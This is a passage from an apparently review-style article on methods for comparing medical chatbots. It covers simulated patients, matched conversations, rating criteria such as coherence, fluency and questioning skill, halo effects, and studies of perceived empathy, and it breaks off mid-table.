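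ResidencyRL's patients use simpler language if they have low health literacy, and they answer only the first question in a message. In Wendi's conversation, the chatbot asks about ibuprofen and stomach pain together, gets an answer about ibuprofen and never asks about the stomach pain again. Some cases add active concealment at one of three levels. The patient admits the truth after one direct question at the mildest level and keeps up the deception for several turns at the hardest. The level has to be the same for both chatbots so that neither gets an easier patient.

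PersonaChatBench shows how much the patient's personality can matter. It gives the same medical facts to five personas, who differ in medical knowledge, trust, privacy, patience and willingness to volunteer information, and to a patient with no assigned personality. The assistants uncovered about 16 percentage points more of the facts from an informed, forthcoming patient than from a private, impatient one with little medical knowledge. They also covered about 7 points more of the questions they should have asked. The twelve best assistants on question coverage were only about 7 points apart, so giving one of them the forthcoming patient and another the private one could easily have reversed their order.

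### Four ways to match the conversations

To match conversations, researchers can have the same simulated patient talk to each chatbot separately, have one person talk to both chatbots at once, use a patient actor, or write most of the conversation in advance and have each chatbot write only the last reply.

| Design | What is held equal | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patient, separate conversations | Facts, disclosure rules and opening message | The same course of conversation, and real human reactions |
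| One person, both chatbots at once | Person, mood and moment | Independence between the conversations |
| Patient actor, separate conversations | Script and training | Exact repetition and low cost |
| Fixed history, different last reply | Every earlier message | Evidence of what each chatbot would have asked |

Having one person talk to both chatbots at once, as in the evaluation of the history-taking chatbot MEDCOD, removes differences between patients. But one chatbot's questions can influence what the person tells the other, and the person may forget what they have told each one. A strict script would reduce these problems.

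Patient actors can follow such a script and still react like people, so they are better than software for testing how a chatbot handles fear or annoyance, but they are less consistent. In Liao's tests, the human role-players' scores varied more from turn to turn than the simulator's did. An actor who plays the same case twice may also improve with practice, so each chatbot should go first in half the pairs.

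The two conversations match most closely when both chatbots continue from the same fixed history. Both might receive the cough conversation up to the point where the man mentions the blood, and raters would compare what they say next. Chatbot A might well tell him to see a doctor within days and tie with the other chatbot, but the comparison would not show that Chatbot A would never have asked about the blood.

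This design is useful, however, for separating skill at diagnosis from skill at interviewing. Gong and colleagues gave several models the same finished conversations and compared their diagnoses. In another experiment, each model questioned the patients itself, but GPT-5 made all the diagnoses. Some models built for medicine diagnosed well from somebody else's interview but did poorly when they had to conduct their own.

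Separate conversations with a simulated patient are probably the best default for comparing whole conversations, because each chatbot can ask its own questions and the conversations are easy to repeat. A fixed conversation history suits narrower questions, such as which chatbot explains a diagnosis more kindly.

### Lucky conversations and repeated runs

Free conversations diverge quickly because each answer affects the next question, and language models usually word their replies a little differently each time. The same chatbot might ask about blood in one run but not in the next, so a win on a single pair of conversations may just be due to chance.

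Suppose chatbot A finds the blood in 30% of conversations and chatbot B in 60%. If each has one conversation, only B finds the blood 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7), and only A finds it 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4). In the remaining 46%, both find it or both miss it. If each has five conversations, B finds the blood more often than A about 75% of the time, and A finds it more often than B about 9% of the time. Researchers are therefore much more likely to notice B's advantage on this case if they repeat the conversations.

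Repeated runs of the same case take up much more of raters' time than they add to software's work. Liévin and colleagues averaged their automatic scores over three runs of each case, but their clinicians compared only one pair of conversations per case. This was sensible, because if raters have time for 100 pairs, 100 different cases will usually give a better estimate of the overall win rate than 20 cases with five runs each. Repeats are more useful for finding out whether a particular failure, such as missing the blood, recurs across runs, and a program can often check that without a rater.

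When researchers run each chatbot several times, they should randomly select which runs the raters read. Picking each chatbot's best run would hide the unreliability that patients would encounter.

### An AI and 17 audiologists meet the same patient

A simulated patient can also talk to human clinicians. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, September 2026) compared an AI system with 17 practising audiologists, who assess and treat hearing problems. It used 58 cases, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English.

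One audiologist and the AI each handled every case, which produced 116 consultations. GPT-5 mini played the patient in all of them. It was told to give short replies in everyday words, and it had no access to the diagnosis. It released a test result only when asked for that test by name, and never more than one per turn. The audiologist and the AI both communicated by text, started from the same short briefing and had at most 30 turns.

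The team removed names, timestamps and other identifying details and standardised the formatting. Four audiologists then rated the consultations, with two scoring each one on 21 items, for 232 ratings in total. Some of the audiologists had also supplied consultations, but none scored their own.

The AI averaged 4.30 out of 5 and the audiologists 2.96. The AI's average score was higher on all 58 cases, by a mean of 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English. Raters scored each consultation separately instead of choosing between two, so these case results come from comparing averages afterwards. When the same rater had scored both consultations on a case, the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs, tied in 3 and scored lower in 5.

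A result this lopsided is unlikely to be luck, but the AI and the audiologists had not prepared equally. The developers had run the AI through 73 training cases with the simulated patient, twice each, and software had graded every attempt on the same 21 items that the raters later used. This process produced 19 rules for the AI to follow. Some dealt with the simulation, such as how to ration the 30 turns and request test results. Others matched items on the scoring form, such as checking that the patient had understood, but the audiologists were not given that form.

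This probably inflated the gap. The largest difference on any item, 1.92 points, was for giving patients written plans and other practical support. An audiologist who normally talks a patient through the next steps in person might not think to type them out. But the scoring form can't easily explain why both raters found fault with decisions about when to refer the patient for further care in 17 of the human consultations and only one of the AI's.

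The study is good evidence that the AI gave better typed consultations under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that it is a better audiologist. A fairer test would give the audiologists the scoring form and a few practice cases. The AI's rules also need checking. Under one rule, it is not supposed to press for urgent care again once a specialist has assessed a new or sudden symptom, even if there are new warning signs. Li and colleagues say that clinicians would have to revise some of the rules before the system could be used with patients. Three of the authors work for Orka Labs, which develops hearing technology, and a fourth is an intern there.

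### Common failures and how to spot them

A simulated patient can give away the diagnosis, usually by naming a disease, or a test finding that points straight to it, before the doctor has asked about either. The safest way to prevent this is to keep the diagnosis out of the patient's record. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their hospital records contained it. The patient can also give subtler hints. In the audiology study, if a test wasn't in the case file, the simulated patient said that the nurse had told them they didn't need it, which an attentive doctor could use to rule out some conditions.

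Some simulated patients are too articulate, and a chatbot that does well with them may struggle with real ones. In Liao's sample consultation, the patient with the lump by the ear recites an MRI report, including the "cartilaginous segment of the external auditory canal", and later responds to vague advice with well-organised questions about antibiotics, surgery and daily care. A frightened person typing on a phone would rarely write like that. Long replies, technical terms that the doctor hasn't used and perfectly ordered symptoms are warning signs.

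Simulated patients may also contradict their own records. ResidencyRL's simulator checks each draft reply for eleven kinds of mistake, but one of its patients, Wendi, still answers "No, nothing else" when the chatbot asks whether she smokes, drinks or uses drugs. Her record shows that she drinks at weekends. The only reliable way to find such errors is to compare the transcripts with the records.

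Using the same language model as both doctor and patient is another risk, because the doctor may phrase questions in the way the patient model understands best, which would give it an advantage over other models. GPT-4o mini played both parts in the MAQuE experiment with harder patients. In PersonaChatBench, GPT-6 Luna played most of the patients, did most of the grading and was one of the 20 assistants tested. It still came last at covering the medical questions, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee an advantage. Researchers can check for this effect by repeating some cases with a different company's model as the patient. If the ranking changes, the original result depended partly on which model played the patient.

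ResidencyRL compares two chatbots that started from the same Gemini model, which also played the patients during training. Only one chatbot had practised on those patients, and clinicians preferred it in 87.6% of pairs. In AgentClinic, which uses a different patient simulator, the trained version diagnosed 85.6% of exam-based cases correctly and the untrained one 81.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two results measure different things, but some of the trained version's advantage may come from its familiarity with the simulated patients.

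The turn limit can also cut one chatbot off. If B uses its last turn to ask about smoking, it can't tell the man to see a doctor, and a rater may conclude that it had no advice to give. Transcripts that end on a question are the obvious sign of this, especially if most of them come from one chatbot. In MAQuE, UltraMedical asked an average of 9.998 questions under a limit of ten, so nearly all its conversations must have run to the limit. DeepSeek-V3 asked about five and stopped on its own. Researchers should tell both chatbots the limit in advance and report how often each one reaches it.

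Finally, researchers need a rule for pairs that go wrong. Liévin and colleagues dropped 3 of their 100 pairs because of discrepancies in the simulated patient's behavior. Deng and colleagues kept conversations that failed their automatic audit. In the five fields other than health, an average of 95.7% of conversations passed. Either policy can be reasonable, but researchers should choose one before they know which chatbot won. If they drop one conversation, they should also drop the other in the pair.

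## Defining coherence, fluency and questioning skill

A rater's verdict depends on what the researchers ask her to decide. In the cough example, chatbot A won on coherence because chatbot B asked twice how long the man had been coughing. *Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a different definition of coherence. Its raters judged whether a chatbot quickly captured the core information with a few logically connected questions, and whether it avoided unnecessary repetition. B might well have won by that definition, since it found out about the blood and A didn't.

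Most researchers would call the first half of that definition questioning skill. Someone who reads only that a chatbot won on coherence can't tell whether it repeated itself less or gathered more information. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question the raters answered.

### Three sets of definitions

Lai and colleagues used their definitions to compare Doctor-R1, a chatbot they had trained to question patients, with four other models. Five lay raters made the comparisons. Liao and colleagues wrote two sets of five criteria, one for medical students judging as doctors and one for lay people judging as patients. They drew on a patient questionnaire from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, and on a review of best practice in patient-centred communication. In *Healthcare Copilot*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2024) added instructions and a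 memory to existing language models and had ChatGPT score the conversations from 1 to 5. Human annotators scored two of the systems as a check.

| What the rater judges | Lai and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out the facts | Part of "coherence" | "Inquiry": collects key information effectively | "Inquiry capability": asks more questions, and more relevant ones |
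| Order and repetition | "Coherence": a few connected questions, no needless repeats | "Logic": logical questions, no repeats | No separate criterion |
| Language | "Clarity": clear, concise, easy to understand | "Clear": easy to understand, especially medical terms | "Conversational fluency": the talk flows and the patient can answer |
| Manner | "Adherence": sounds like a professional doctor; "empathy" | "Patient" (doctor's side); "understand" and "empathy" (patient's side) | None |
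| Medical content | None for lay raters | "Diagnosis" (doctor's side); "effective" (patient's side) | "Response accuracy"; "response safety" |
| Overall | None | "Total", once for each side | None |

Even the two "totals" measure different things. The medical students weighed information gathering, logic, diagnosis and care, while the lay people chose the chatbot that seemed more credible, reliable and professional, so a chatbot could win the lay comparison by sounding confident.

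The studies also differ on whether some behaviours are good or bad. In the study by Ren and colleagues, a chatbot earned a higher safety score if it made clear that it was an AI. Lai and colleagues told their raters to prefer chatbots that avoided "AI-like or mechanical language". In MAQuE, the test by Gong and colleagues, a chatbot that reveals it is an AI can get the lowest score for adherence to the doctor's role. A chatbot that offers a diagnosis can also get the lowest score, because its only job in that test is to ask questions. Marking a chatbot down for being honest that it is an AI may make sense in a role-playing exercise, but it seems a mistake for a chatbot that patients will use.

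Researchers also classify the same fault differently. Some models, for example, ask half a dozen questions in one message, which Ren and colleagues discuss as a problem of fluency and Gong and colleagues as one of adherence. A lay rater in the Doctor-R1 study could reasonably have counted it as a lack of clarity.

### Coherence

A rater can spot most failures of coherence without medical training, because repeated questions, contradictions and replies that ignore the patient's last message are visible in the transcript. When the man with the cough mentions blood, a coherent chatbot might ask how much there was and when he last saw it, while an incoherent one might ignore this, ask about hay fever in the family and, three turns later, ask whether he has coughed anything up.

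Some apparent jumps make medical sense, though. If the man mentions blood and the chatbot asks whether one of his legs is swollen, a lay rater may think the question is unrelated. A clinician would recognise that the chatbot is checking for a blood clot that has travelled from the leg to the lungs. The chatbot can avoid the misunderstanding by explaining why it asks, which patients would probably appreciate too.

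Doctors sometimes repeat a question because the first answer was vague, so Gong and colleagues penalise only questions about something the patient has already clearly answered. Their definition of coherence also covers contradictions and flow, but not how much the chatbot finds out. Lay raters ranked Doctor-R1 first for coherence, but it trailed five other models on that measure in MAQuE. The wording of the definitions may explain only part of the difference, because an LLM judge gave the MAQuE scores and the opponents were not all the same.

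A narrow definition like MAQuE's is better for pairwise comparison. If finding the facts counts towards both coherence and questioning skill, a chatbot can win on both criteria for the same achievement.

### Fluency

*MEDCOD* (Compton, Valmianski and colleagues, 2021) used fluency in its plain sense, to mean how fluent and grammatically correct a question was. For example, "Have you coughed up any blood?" is fluent, but "Is there blood happening in your cough?" isn't. Judging this takes a good command of the language but no medical knowledge.

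Fluent language can still be hard to understand. "Have you experienced any haemoptysis?" is grammatical, but most patients wouldn't know that "haemoptysis" means coughing up blood. Clinicians may miss this failure of clarity because they know the word.

Ren and colleagues defined fluency more broadly, as whether the chatbot could deal with the patient's questions and the patient could easily answer. GPT-3.5 scored only 2.40 out of 5. It wrote good English, so bad grammar can't be the main reason. Ren's team noticed that it tended to deliver a lot of information instead of holding a conversation. Under Compton's definition, GPT-3.5 would probably have scored close to 5.

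MEDCOD, a history-taking system designed to sound less like a form, illustrates why fluency and empathy need separate ratings. Five medical professionals rated the questions that three versions of the system produced for the same 100 points in real online consultations. One version had learned a single expert-written wording for each question. Another varied the wording, and the full system also thanked the patient, sympathised or apologised for asking a personal question.

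| Version | Fluency (out of 5) | Empathy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One expert wording | 4.94 | 2.77 |
| Varied wording | 4.83 | 2.81 |
| Varied wording and emotional phrases | 4.73 | 3.89 |

From the first version to the last, empathy rose by 1.12 points and fluency fell by 0.21. The emotional phrases account for nearly all the gain in empathy but only about half the loss of fluency, since the varied wording had already lowered fluency by 0.11. The gain might be smaller in ordinary use, because Compton and colleagues kept only examples where their software predicted the appropriate kind of emotional phrase, if any, with more than 80% confidence. The raters also saw single questions, so they couldn't tell whether "I'm sorry to hear that" would become annoying by the fifth time.

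All three versions already scored near the top of the fluency scale in 2021. Among the models that Liao and colleagues tested in 2024, repetitive wording was most closely tied to human preferences when both models were weak. Grammar may not have mattered much to overall verdicts even before 2021. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), a study of a general chatbot, found that relevance and initiative had the clearest relationship with overall quality, and that poor grammar did not necessarily lead to a low overall rating.

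Grammar therefore probably no longer separates the leading models in English, though this is partly a guess because recent fluency ratings of medical chatbots are hard to find. Grammar may still separate small models, or models that write in languages with little training text or in the mix of Hindi and English that the Indian chatbot's users write. In other comparisons, researchers can expect many ties, like the eleven out of twenty in the cough example, and would learn more by asking about clarity.

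### Questioning skill

Raters can see from a transcript what the chatbot asked, but they need medical knowledge or a list of the facts to know what it should have asked. Lay raters who judge whether a chatbot captured the "core information", as in the Doctor-R1 study, have to guess which information is core. "Does anything come up when you cough, such as phlegm or blood?" is much more useful than the friendlier "Does the cough bother you?" because the answer could change what the patient should do next.

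The most direct measure of questioning skill is coverage, the share of relevant facts that the chatbot obtains. Gong and colleagues count how many of a case's small facts come out in the conversation. In their main comparison of models, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 38.5%. The drawback of coverage is that every fact counts equally. In one sample case, about a 65-year-old farmer with a sore lower lip, four of the eleven facts describe how dry or painful the lip is, while his history of skin cancers counts as one. Researchers could fix this by marking in advance the few facts that a chatbot must not miss.

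Relevance is the share of questions that bear on the case, and scores depend heavily on how that is defined. Liao and colleagues counted a question as accurate only if the answer was in the patient's record, and the best model scored 31% on their hospital cases. Under this definition, a doctor who asks about fever to rule out an infection gets no credit if nobody recorded the patient's temperature. The highest relevance score in MAQuE's main comparison of models was 95%. The models and cases differed, but the stricter definition must account for much of the gap. MAQuE's published rules for judging relevance are also identical to those for coverage, so it is unclear what its judge scored.

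High relevance doesn't guarantee good coverage. When Gong and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a checklist of topics to ask about, such as symptoms and medical history, its relevance rose from 90% to 98%, but its coverage fell from 40% to 35% and its coherence score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 out of 1.

To measure order, Liao and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn the information the chatbot collected into the patient's record. Records usually start with age and sex, then give the main complaint, the history and the test results. That order is a doubtful standard, because a good doctor will follow up at once when a patient mentions blood. Missing facts also count as changes, so the measure partly repeats coverage, and the seven models ranked nearly the same on both. A clinician's judgment of whether urgent questions came early enough would be more useful.

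Repetition is easier to count. Liao's team calculated the share of two-word sequences in a conversation that were distinct. On cases adapted from exams, InternLM repeated itself least, with a score of 95.5%, but it also had the lowest coverage, 15.4%. A chatbot can easily avoid repetition by saying little. A repeated "thank you" also lowers the score much as a repeated question does, so the score reflects style more than questioning.

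Finally, questioning skill includes stopping at the right time. Ren and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to give higher scores for more questions, which favours chatbots that go on too long, whereas Lai and colleagues' wording favours "few" questions. Lai and colleagues found that between the fifth and tenth turns, GPT-4.1's coverage rose from 33% to 46% and its diagnostic accuracy from 54% to 60%. Doctor-R1's coverage rose by six percentage points, but its accuracy rose only from 58% to 60%, which could easily be chance. The extra questions were probably worth a patient's time with GPT-4.1, but this is less clear with Doctor-R1. The right number of turns varies by case, but a chatbot should always ask about danger signs before it stops.

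### A better read with fewer facts

Suppose two chatbots interview the farmer. He tells both that his lower lip has been dry and sore for four weeks, which reveals two of the eleven facts. The questions are invented, but the facts come from the MAQuE case.

Chatbot C says that this must make eating unpleasant. It asks whether his lip is always dry (it is), whether the pain comes and goes (it does) and whether he has tried Vaseline (he has, but it didn't help). It then thanks him and ends the conversation.

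Chatbot D asks the patient for his age and sex (65, male), his job (farmer), whether he licks his lips (no) and what he puts on them (only Vaseline). It asks about his job again, then about past skin problems (several skin cancers).

| Measure | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
|---|---|---|
| Facts obtained | 5 of 11 (45%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Questions that produced a new fact | 3 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 1 |

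C would probably win on coherence, and it was also more relevant and repeated itself less. But the farmer has actinic cheilitis, sun damage to the lip that can turn into cancer. The best clues are his outdoor job and his earlier skin cancers. C learned about neither, so a rater who picks the smoother interview would pick the one that missed the best evidence for the diagnosis.

Real models can also score higher on coherence while gathering less information. In MAQuE, DeepSeek-V3 beat the much smaller Qwen3-8B on coherence (0.89 to 0.75) and clarity (0.75 to 0.64). Yet it obtained only 23% of the facts, against Qwen's 32%, mainly because it asked roughly half as many questions. GPT-5 made the correct diagnosis from 55.5% of DeepSeek's interviews and 65.0% of Qwen's.

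### The halo effect

Good definitions of coherence, fluency and questioning skill don't help much if raters ignore them. A rater who likes a chatbot because it sympathises with a patient about his cough may also rate its questions and its English highly. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which one impression influences judgments of other qualities.

The usual sign is that ratings on different criteria rise and fall together. Researchers measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if two sets of ratings are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. *FineD-Eval* (2022) found that ratings of general chatbot conversations on eleven criteria were all related, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.88. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found a stronger link when people read other users' conversations with chatbots that recommend films. They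 rated the results, the interaction and the chatbot's competence almost as if they were one thing, which the study describes as a "pronounced halo effect". Raters of medical transcripts usually also read conversations in which they took no part.

Raters can probably tell coherence and questioning skill apart, though, if the instructions are clear. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports mostly moderate or low correlations, below 0.5, between criteria in human ratings of several kinds of generated text. In conversations, avoiding repetition and asking a good amount of questions, which are close to coherence and questioning skill, had little correlation with most other criteria. In Ren's human check, annotators gave plain GPT-4 1.00 for questioning and 3.44 for fluency. The MEDCOD raters also marked fluency down as they marked empathy up, which a simple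 halo effect wouldn't produce.

Scores on different criteria can also correlate because some chatbots really are better at everything, so a correlation doesn't prove a halo. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of seven audio models, naturalness and response quality had a correlation of 0.97 across the models' average scores, but naturalness was only weakly related to the other criteria across the 776 individual conversations. Researchers who suspect a halo should therefore look at individual conversations and be wary of correlations across a handful of systems. In the medical comparisons by Liao and colleagues, human criteria were only weakly related when both models were strong.

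One fault can also lower scores on two criteria. When Ren's team removed the memory from its best system, the system began to repeat questions. Its questioning score fell from 4.62 to 4.04 and its fluency score from 4.06 to 3.84. Both drops make sense, since repeated questions waste turns and annoy patients.

A better test would be to add some grammatical mistakes to the chatbot's messages in a finished transcript without changing the content. If the score for questioning skill then falls, the raters are letting one criterion affect another.

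### Keeping the criteria apart

The most obvious remedy is to have raters judge every pair on one criterion before they start on the next. By the time they return to a pair, they may have forgotten which chatbot they liked. With four criteria and twenty pairs, this takes eighty readings instead of twenty. Giving each criterion to different raters takes about as many readings and prevents them from remembering their judgments on other criteria, but finding a chatbot charming can still influence each rater's judgment.

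Written anchors, which are short descriptions of what deserves each score, take less work. For coherence, Gong and colleagues describe a 5 as natural flow without unnecessary repetition, a 3 as noticeable repetition or weak links between questions, and a 1 as many repeated or contradictory questions. Ren and colleagues described only the two ends of their fluency scale, so ChatGPT had no definition of a 3. In a pairwise comparison, the anchors should explain what makes one conversation better and when to call the two equal. The instructions could also require raters to quote the line that decided their verdict, such as a question from the conversation whose questions they preferred.

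Using fewer criteria also helps, since raters can't give ten independent opinions about a short conversation. The study of film recommendations suggests merging only the criteria that raters barely distinguish. For medical chatbots, clarity could replace fluency in most comparisons. Merging coherence with questioning skill would be a mistake, however closely the two are correlated, because chatbots C and D would then look about equal.

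Raters should judge questioning skill last and get the list of facts only then. A rater who already knows that chatbot A missed the blood will struggle to judge it fairly on anything else.

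## Judging empathy

In the cough example, a rater who wasn't the patient judged chatbot A more empathetic because it expressed sympathy and chatbot B didn't. A man who has been coughing up blood might feel better understood by B, which asked about the blood and took it seriously. A program that counted sympathetic phrases would find two in A's conversation and none in B's, but the count wouldn't measure whether they comforted him.

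"Empathy" can therefore refer to what a patient feels during a conversation, what an outsider perceives when reading it, or which phrases the text contains. Researchers have studied all three. In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), volunteers talked to chatbots about their own mental health and rated how well each one understood and comforted them. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) analysed the emotional content of replies to 100 patient questions.

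Most pairwise comparisons measure only how empathetic a chatbot seems to an outsider, because the raters took no part in the conversations. They could measure the empathy a patient feels from a chatbot if the same patient talked to both chatbots and then chose between them. The patient actors who rated AMIE did take part in the conversations, but they weren't ill and had no real worries for the chatbot to respond to.

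### Doctors on Reddit

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence that a chatbot can seem more empathetic than a doctor. The researchers took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer physicians answer strangers, and put each one to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. For each question, three clinicians from a team of five read the physician's reply and ChatGPT's in random order, without being told who wrote which. They chose the better reply, then scored both for quality and for "empathy or bedside manner" from 1 to 5.

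The clinicians judged the chatbot's reply better overall in 78.6% of 585 judgments. They rated each reply's empathy on a scale rather than directly choosing the more empathetic reply. Based on average scores, 45.1% of the chatbot's replies were empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

Raters didn't always prefer the reply with the higher empathy score. When someone asked about a blow to the head, all three raters chose the chatbot's reply, which scored 4.67 for empathy against the physician's 2.33, even though the physician's scored higher for quality. But when someone asked about a cough that had lasted three to four weeks, two of the three preferred the physician's reply, although the chatbot's scored slightly higher for both quality and empathy.

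The study is weak evidence about whole conversations. ChatGPT answered only single messages, so it never had to question a patient or stay sympathetic over many turns. The physicians were writing to strangers for free, often in a sentence or two, and might write differently to their own patients. The five raters also co-authored the study.

### Who people think wrote the reply

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) repeated the comparison with 65 of the same questions and 1,454 people in the United States. Each person read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply. The researchers told some people that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who actually wrote it.

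| Average empathy rating (1 to 5) | Label: physician | Label: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's replies | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physicians' replies | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Replies scored about 0.3 points higher for empathy when raters believed a physician had written them, whoever actually wrote them. The chatbot's replies scored about one point higher than physicians' replies with the same label, so they still scored higher when both were labeled correctly (3.30 to 2.58). Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern.

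The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. The paper gives overall averages of 3.25 for the chatbot and 2.60 for the physicians, which don't fit the four figures in the table. The researchers also excluded anyone who misidentified the supposed author. Only about a third of the remaining participants had the chatbot label, perhaps because more people with that label failed the check. This may have distorted the label's effect.

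To find out what made the difference, eleven students rated the replies for thirteen features without knowing who had written them. The physicians' replies seemed much more rushed, scoring 2.42 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 1.11 for the chatbot's. The chatbot's replies also showed more signs of listening to the particular patient, used more collaborative language and did more to encourage follow-up. They offered more validation of feelings, reassurance and praise for seeking help too, but these gaps weren't the largest. The physicians might therefore have gained more from responding to details in the patient's message than from adding "I'm sorry to hear that".

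Later experiments found a weaker effect of the label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate relationship advice written by humans or by GPT-4. Among the 641 participants in the first experiment, average ratings were slightly lower under the AI label on every measure, but none of the differences met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had chosen the advice that sounded most human, which may have made the label matter less.

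Festor and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Yin and by Rubin in which people wrote about a difficult experience of their own and received a reply. In both, people responded less favourably when they believed the reply came from an AI. This belief may matter more to someone seeking support than to someone reading advice for somebody else, although the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

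An AI label probably matters little when comparing two chatbots, since it should lower both scores by a similar amount. It matters more when a chatbot is compared with a doctor, because patients will usually know which one they are talking to. Most researchers hide the source from raters, but raters can sometimes still tell. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medicines, three evaluators each recognised at least 98.6% of the chatbot's replies.

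### Fifteen studies together

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other health workers. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot got significantly higher empathy ratings. The team could pool results from 13 studies, though not exactly the same 13, and found a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in the chatbots' favour. This is the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings, which allows studies that used different scales to be combined. At 0.87, a chatbot's reply would outscore a human's about 73% of the time.

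The results varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any particular clinic. They ranged from 2.08 in the chatbot's favour, for replies to patient complaints, to 0.99 in favour of human dermatologists. The reviewers estimated that 97% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance.

None of the raters had asked or answered the questions, and all of them judged text. In one study, patients heard the chatbot's answers as speech, but the raters read a transcript. Howcroft and colleagues judged nine studies to be at moderate risk of bias and six at serious risk. Some studies had used hand-picked questions or Reddit posts, and in others a human had blocked the chatbot's unsafe replies before anyone rated them.

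Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, usually a single question. The exception used the CARE scale, a ten-item questionnaire about how well a clinician listens to, understands and involves the patient. It found a difference of only 0.15, the smallest chatbot advantage in the pooled analysis. That study used just four common patient emails, so it doesn't prove that better questionnaires would shrink the gap, but it is a good reason to try them.

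The two studies that favoured humans both concerned dermatology. One counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in chats with Med-PaLM 2, a model built to answer medical questions. The clinicians used more of these expressions in total, but the model used more of the compassionate ones. Nobody had instructed the model to be empathetic. Because this study counted phrases, it doesn't directly contradict studies based on readers' impressions.

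In the other dermatology study, by Reynolds and colleagues, physicians rated dermatologists' replies as more empathetic than ChatGPT's. Non-physicians also rated the dermatologists higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. The dermatologists were answering their own patients and could see their records, which was true of clinicians in only one other study in the review. The results of that study favoured the chatbot, so knowing the patient may help a doctor sound more empathetic but evidently doesn't guarantee it.

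A newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), found a pooled difference of 1.02 from four studies. The review is weak confirmation because it draws on some of the same research, including the Reddit comparison by Ayers and colleagues.

Newer chatbots still do well on that forum's questions, but their empathy ratings differ. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), four doctors rated replies to 50 recent r/AskDocs questions. The share of negative empathy ratings was highest for replies from users tagged as physicians, lower for GPT-5, and lowest for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

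### Emotional support in HEART

*HEART* (2026) tested replies within longer conversations about problems such as grief, overwork and family conflict, whereas the forum studies used isolated questions. It used 300 dialogue histories, each ending with a message from the person seeking support. Three people and 16 language models each wrote the next message, and human raters then compared pairs of these messages about 42,000 times. The raters had no rubric and simply chose the message that best continued the conversation "in a natural and empathic way".

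In comparisons between a model and a person, raters chose the model 46.8% of the time and the person 35.8%, with 17.4% ties. Excluding ties, they chose the model about 57% of the time. Among other reasons, raters said they chose a message because it named the seeker's feeling, offered a manageable next step or sounded natural. The researchers think the models also benefited from being polite, fluent and steady, while people could be blunt, hesitant or tired.

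People used a wider range of approaches, such as suggesting another way to see the problem, whereas models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement. When the seeker was angry or refused help, the models tended to keep reassuring, while people more often acknowledged the tension or set a boundary. This difference seems to have mattered, because the leading models lost their advantage over the average person in these cases. However, only 20 of the 300 histories involved an angry seeker or one who refused help.

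*HEART* controlled for length better than the forum studies, because both people and models had to write one to three sentences. But *HEART* explicitly told the models to acknowledge feelings, while the instructions for people, as the paper describes them, emphasised a natural tone and respect for boundaries. This difference may have given the models an advantage with raters who were looking for empathy.

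There is also reason for some caution about the exact percentages. The paper gives inconsistent numbers of models and raters, and it reports ties even though it states that the judges had to pick a winner. Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model, Polaris 4.0, ranked second.

Because raters compared one message at a time, *HEART* doesn't show whether people would tire of a model's sympathy over a whole conversation. It measured perceived empathy but not how supported someone feels afterwards, a distinction the paper makes.

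### What distorts empathy ratings

Length is the most obvious possible explanation for the chatbot's advantage. In the original Reddit comparison, the chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. Ayers and colleagues found that longer physician replies did better. When the physician's reply was among the longest quarter, raters preferred the chatbot in 62.0% of judgments, compared with 78.6% overall. But that quarter included replies as short as 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168. The analysis therefore didn't compare replies of similar length, and length may explain more of the result than the analysis suggests.

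One study in the review by Howcroft and colleagues tested short and full versions of ChatGPT's replies to questions about breast reconstruction. The full replies scored significantly higher for empathy than replies from surgeons and other clinicians, but the short ones didn't. A longer reply has more room to address the patient's worries, and a patient may reasonably see that as care, so the extra words weren't necessarily padding. Researchers could set the same word limit for both chatbots and repeat some comparisons without it, to see how much the result depends on length.

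Stock phrases are harder to detect, because they become annoying only when a chatbot repeats them. In the 2023 psychiatric study, 14 volunteers, ranging from healthy to severely depressed, each talked to four chatbots and rated them from 1 to 4. One version of ChatGPT had instructions to show empathy, and another didn't.

| Average rating (1 to 4) | With empathy instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
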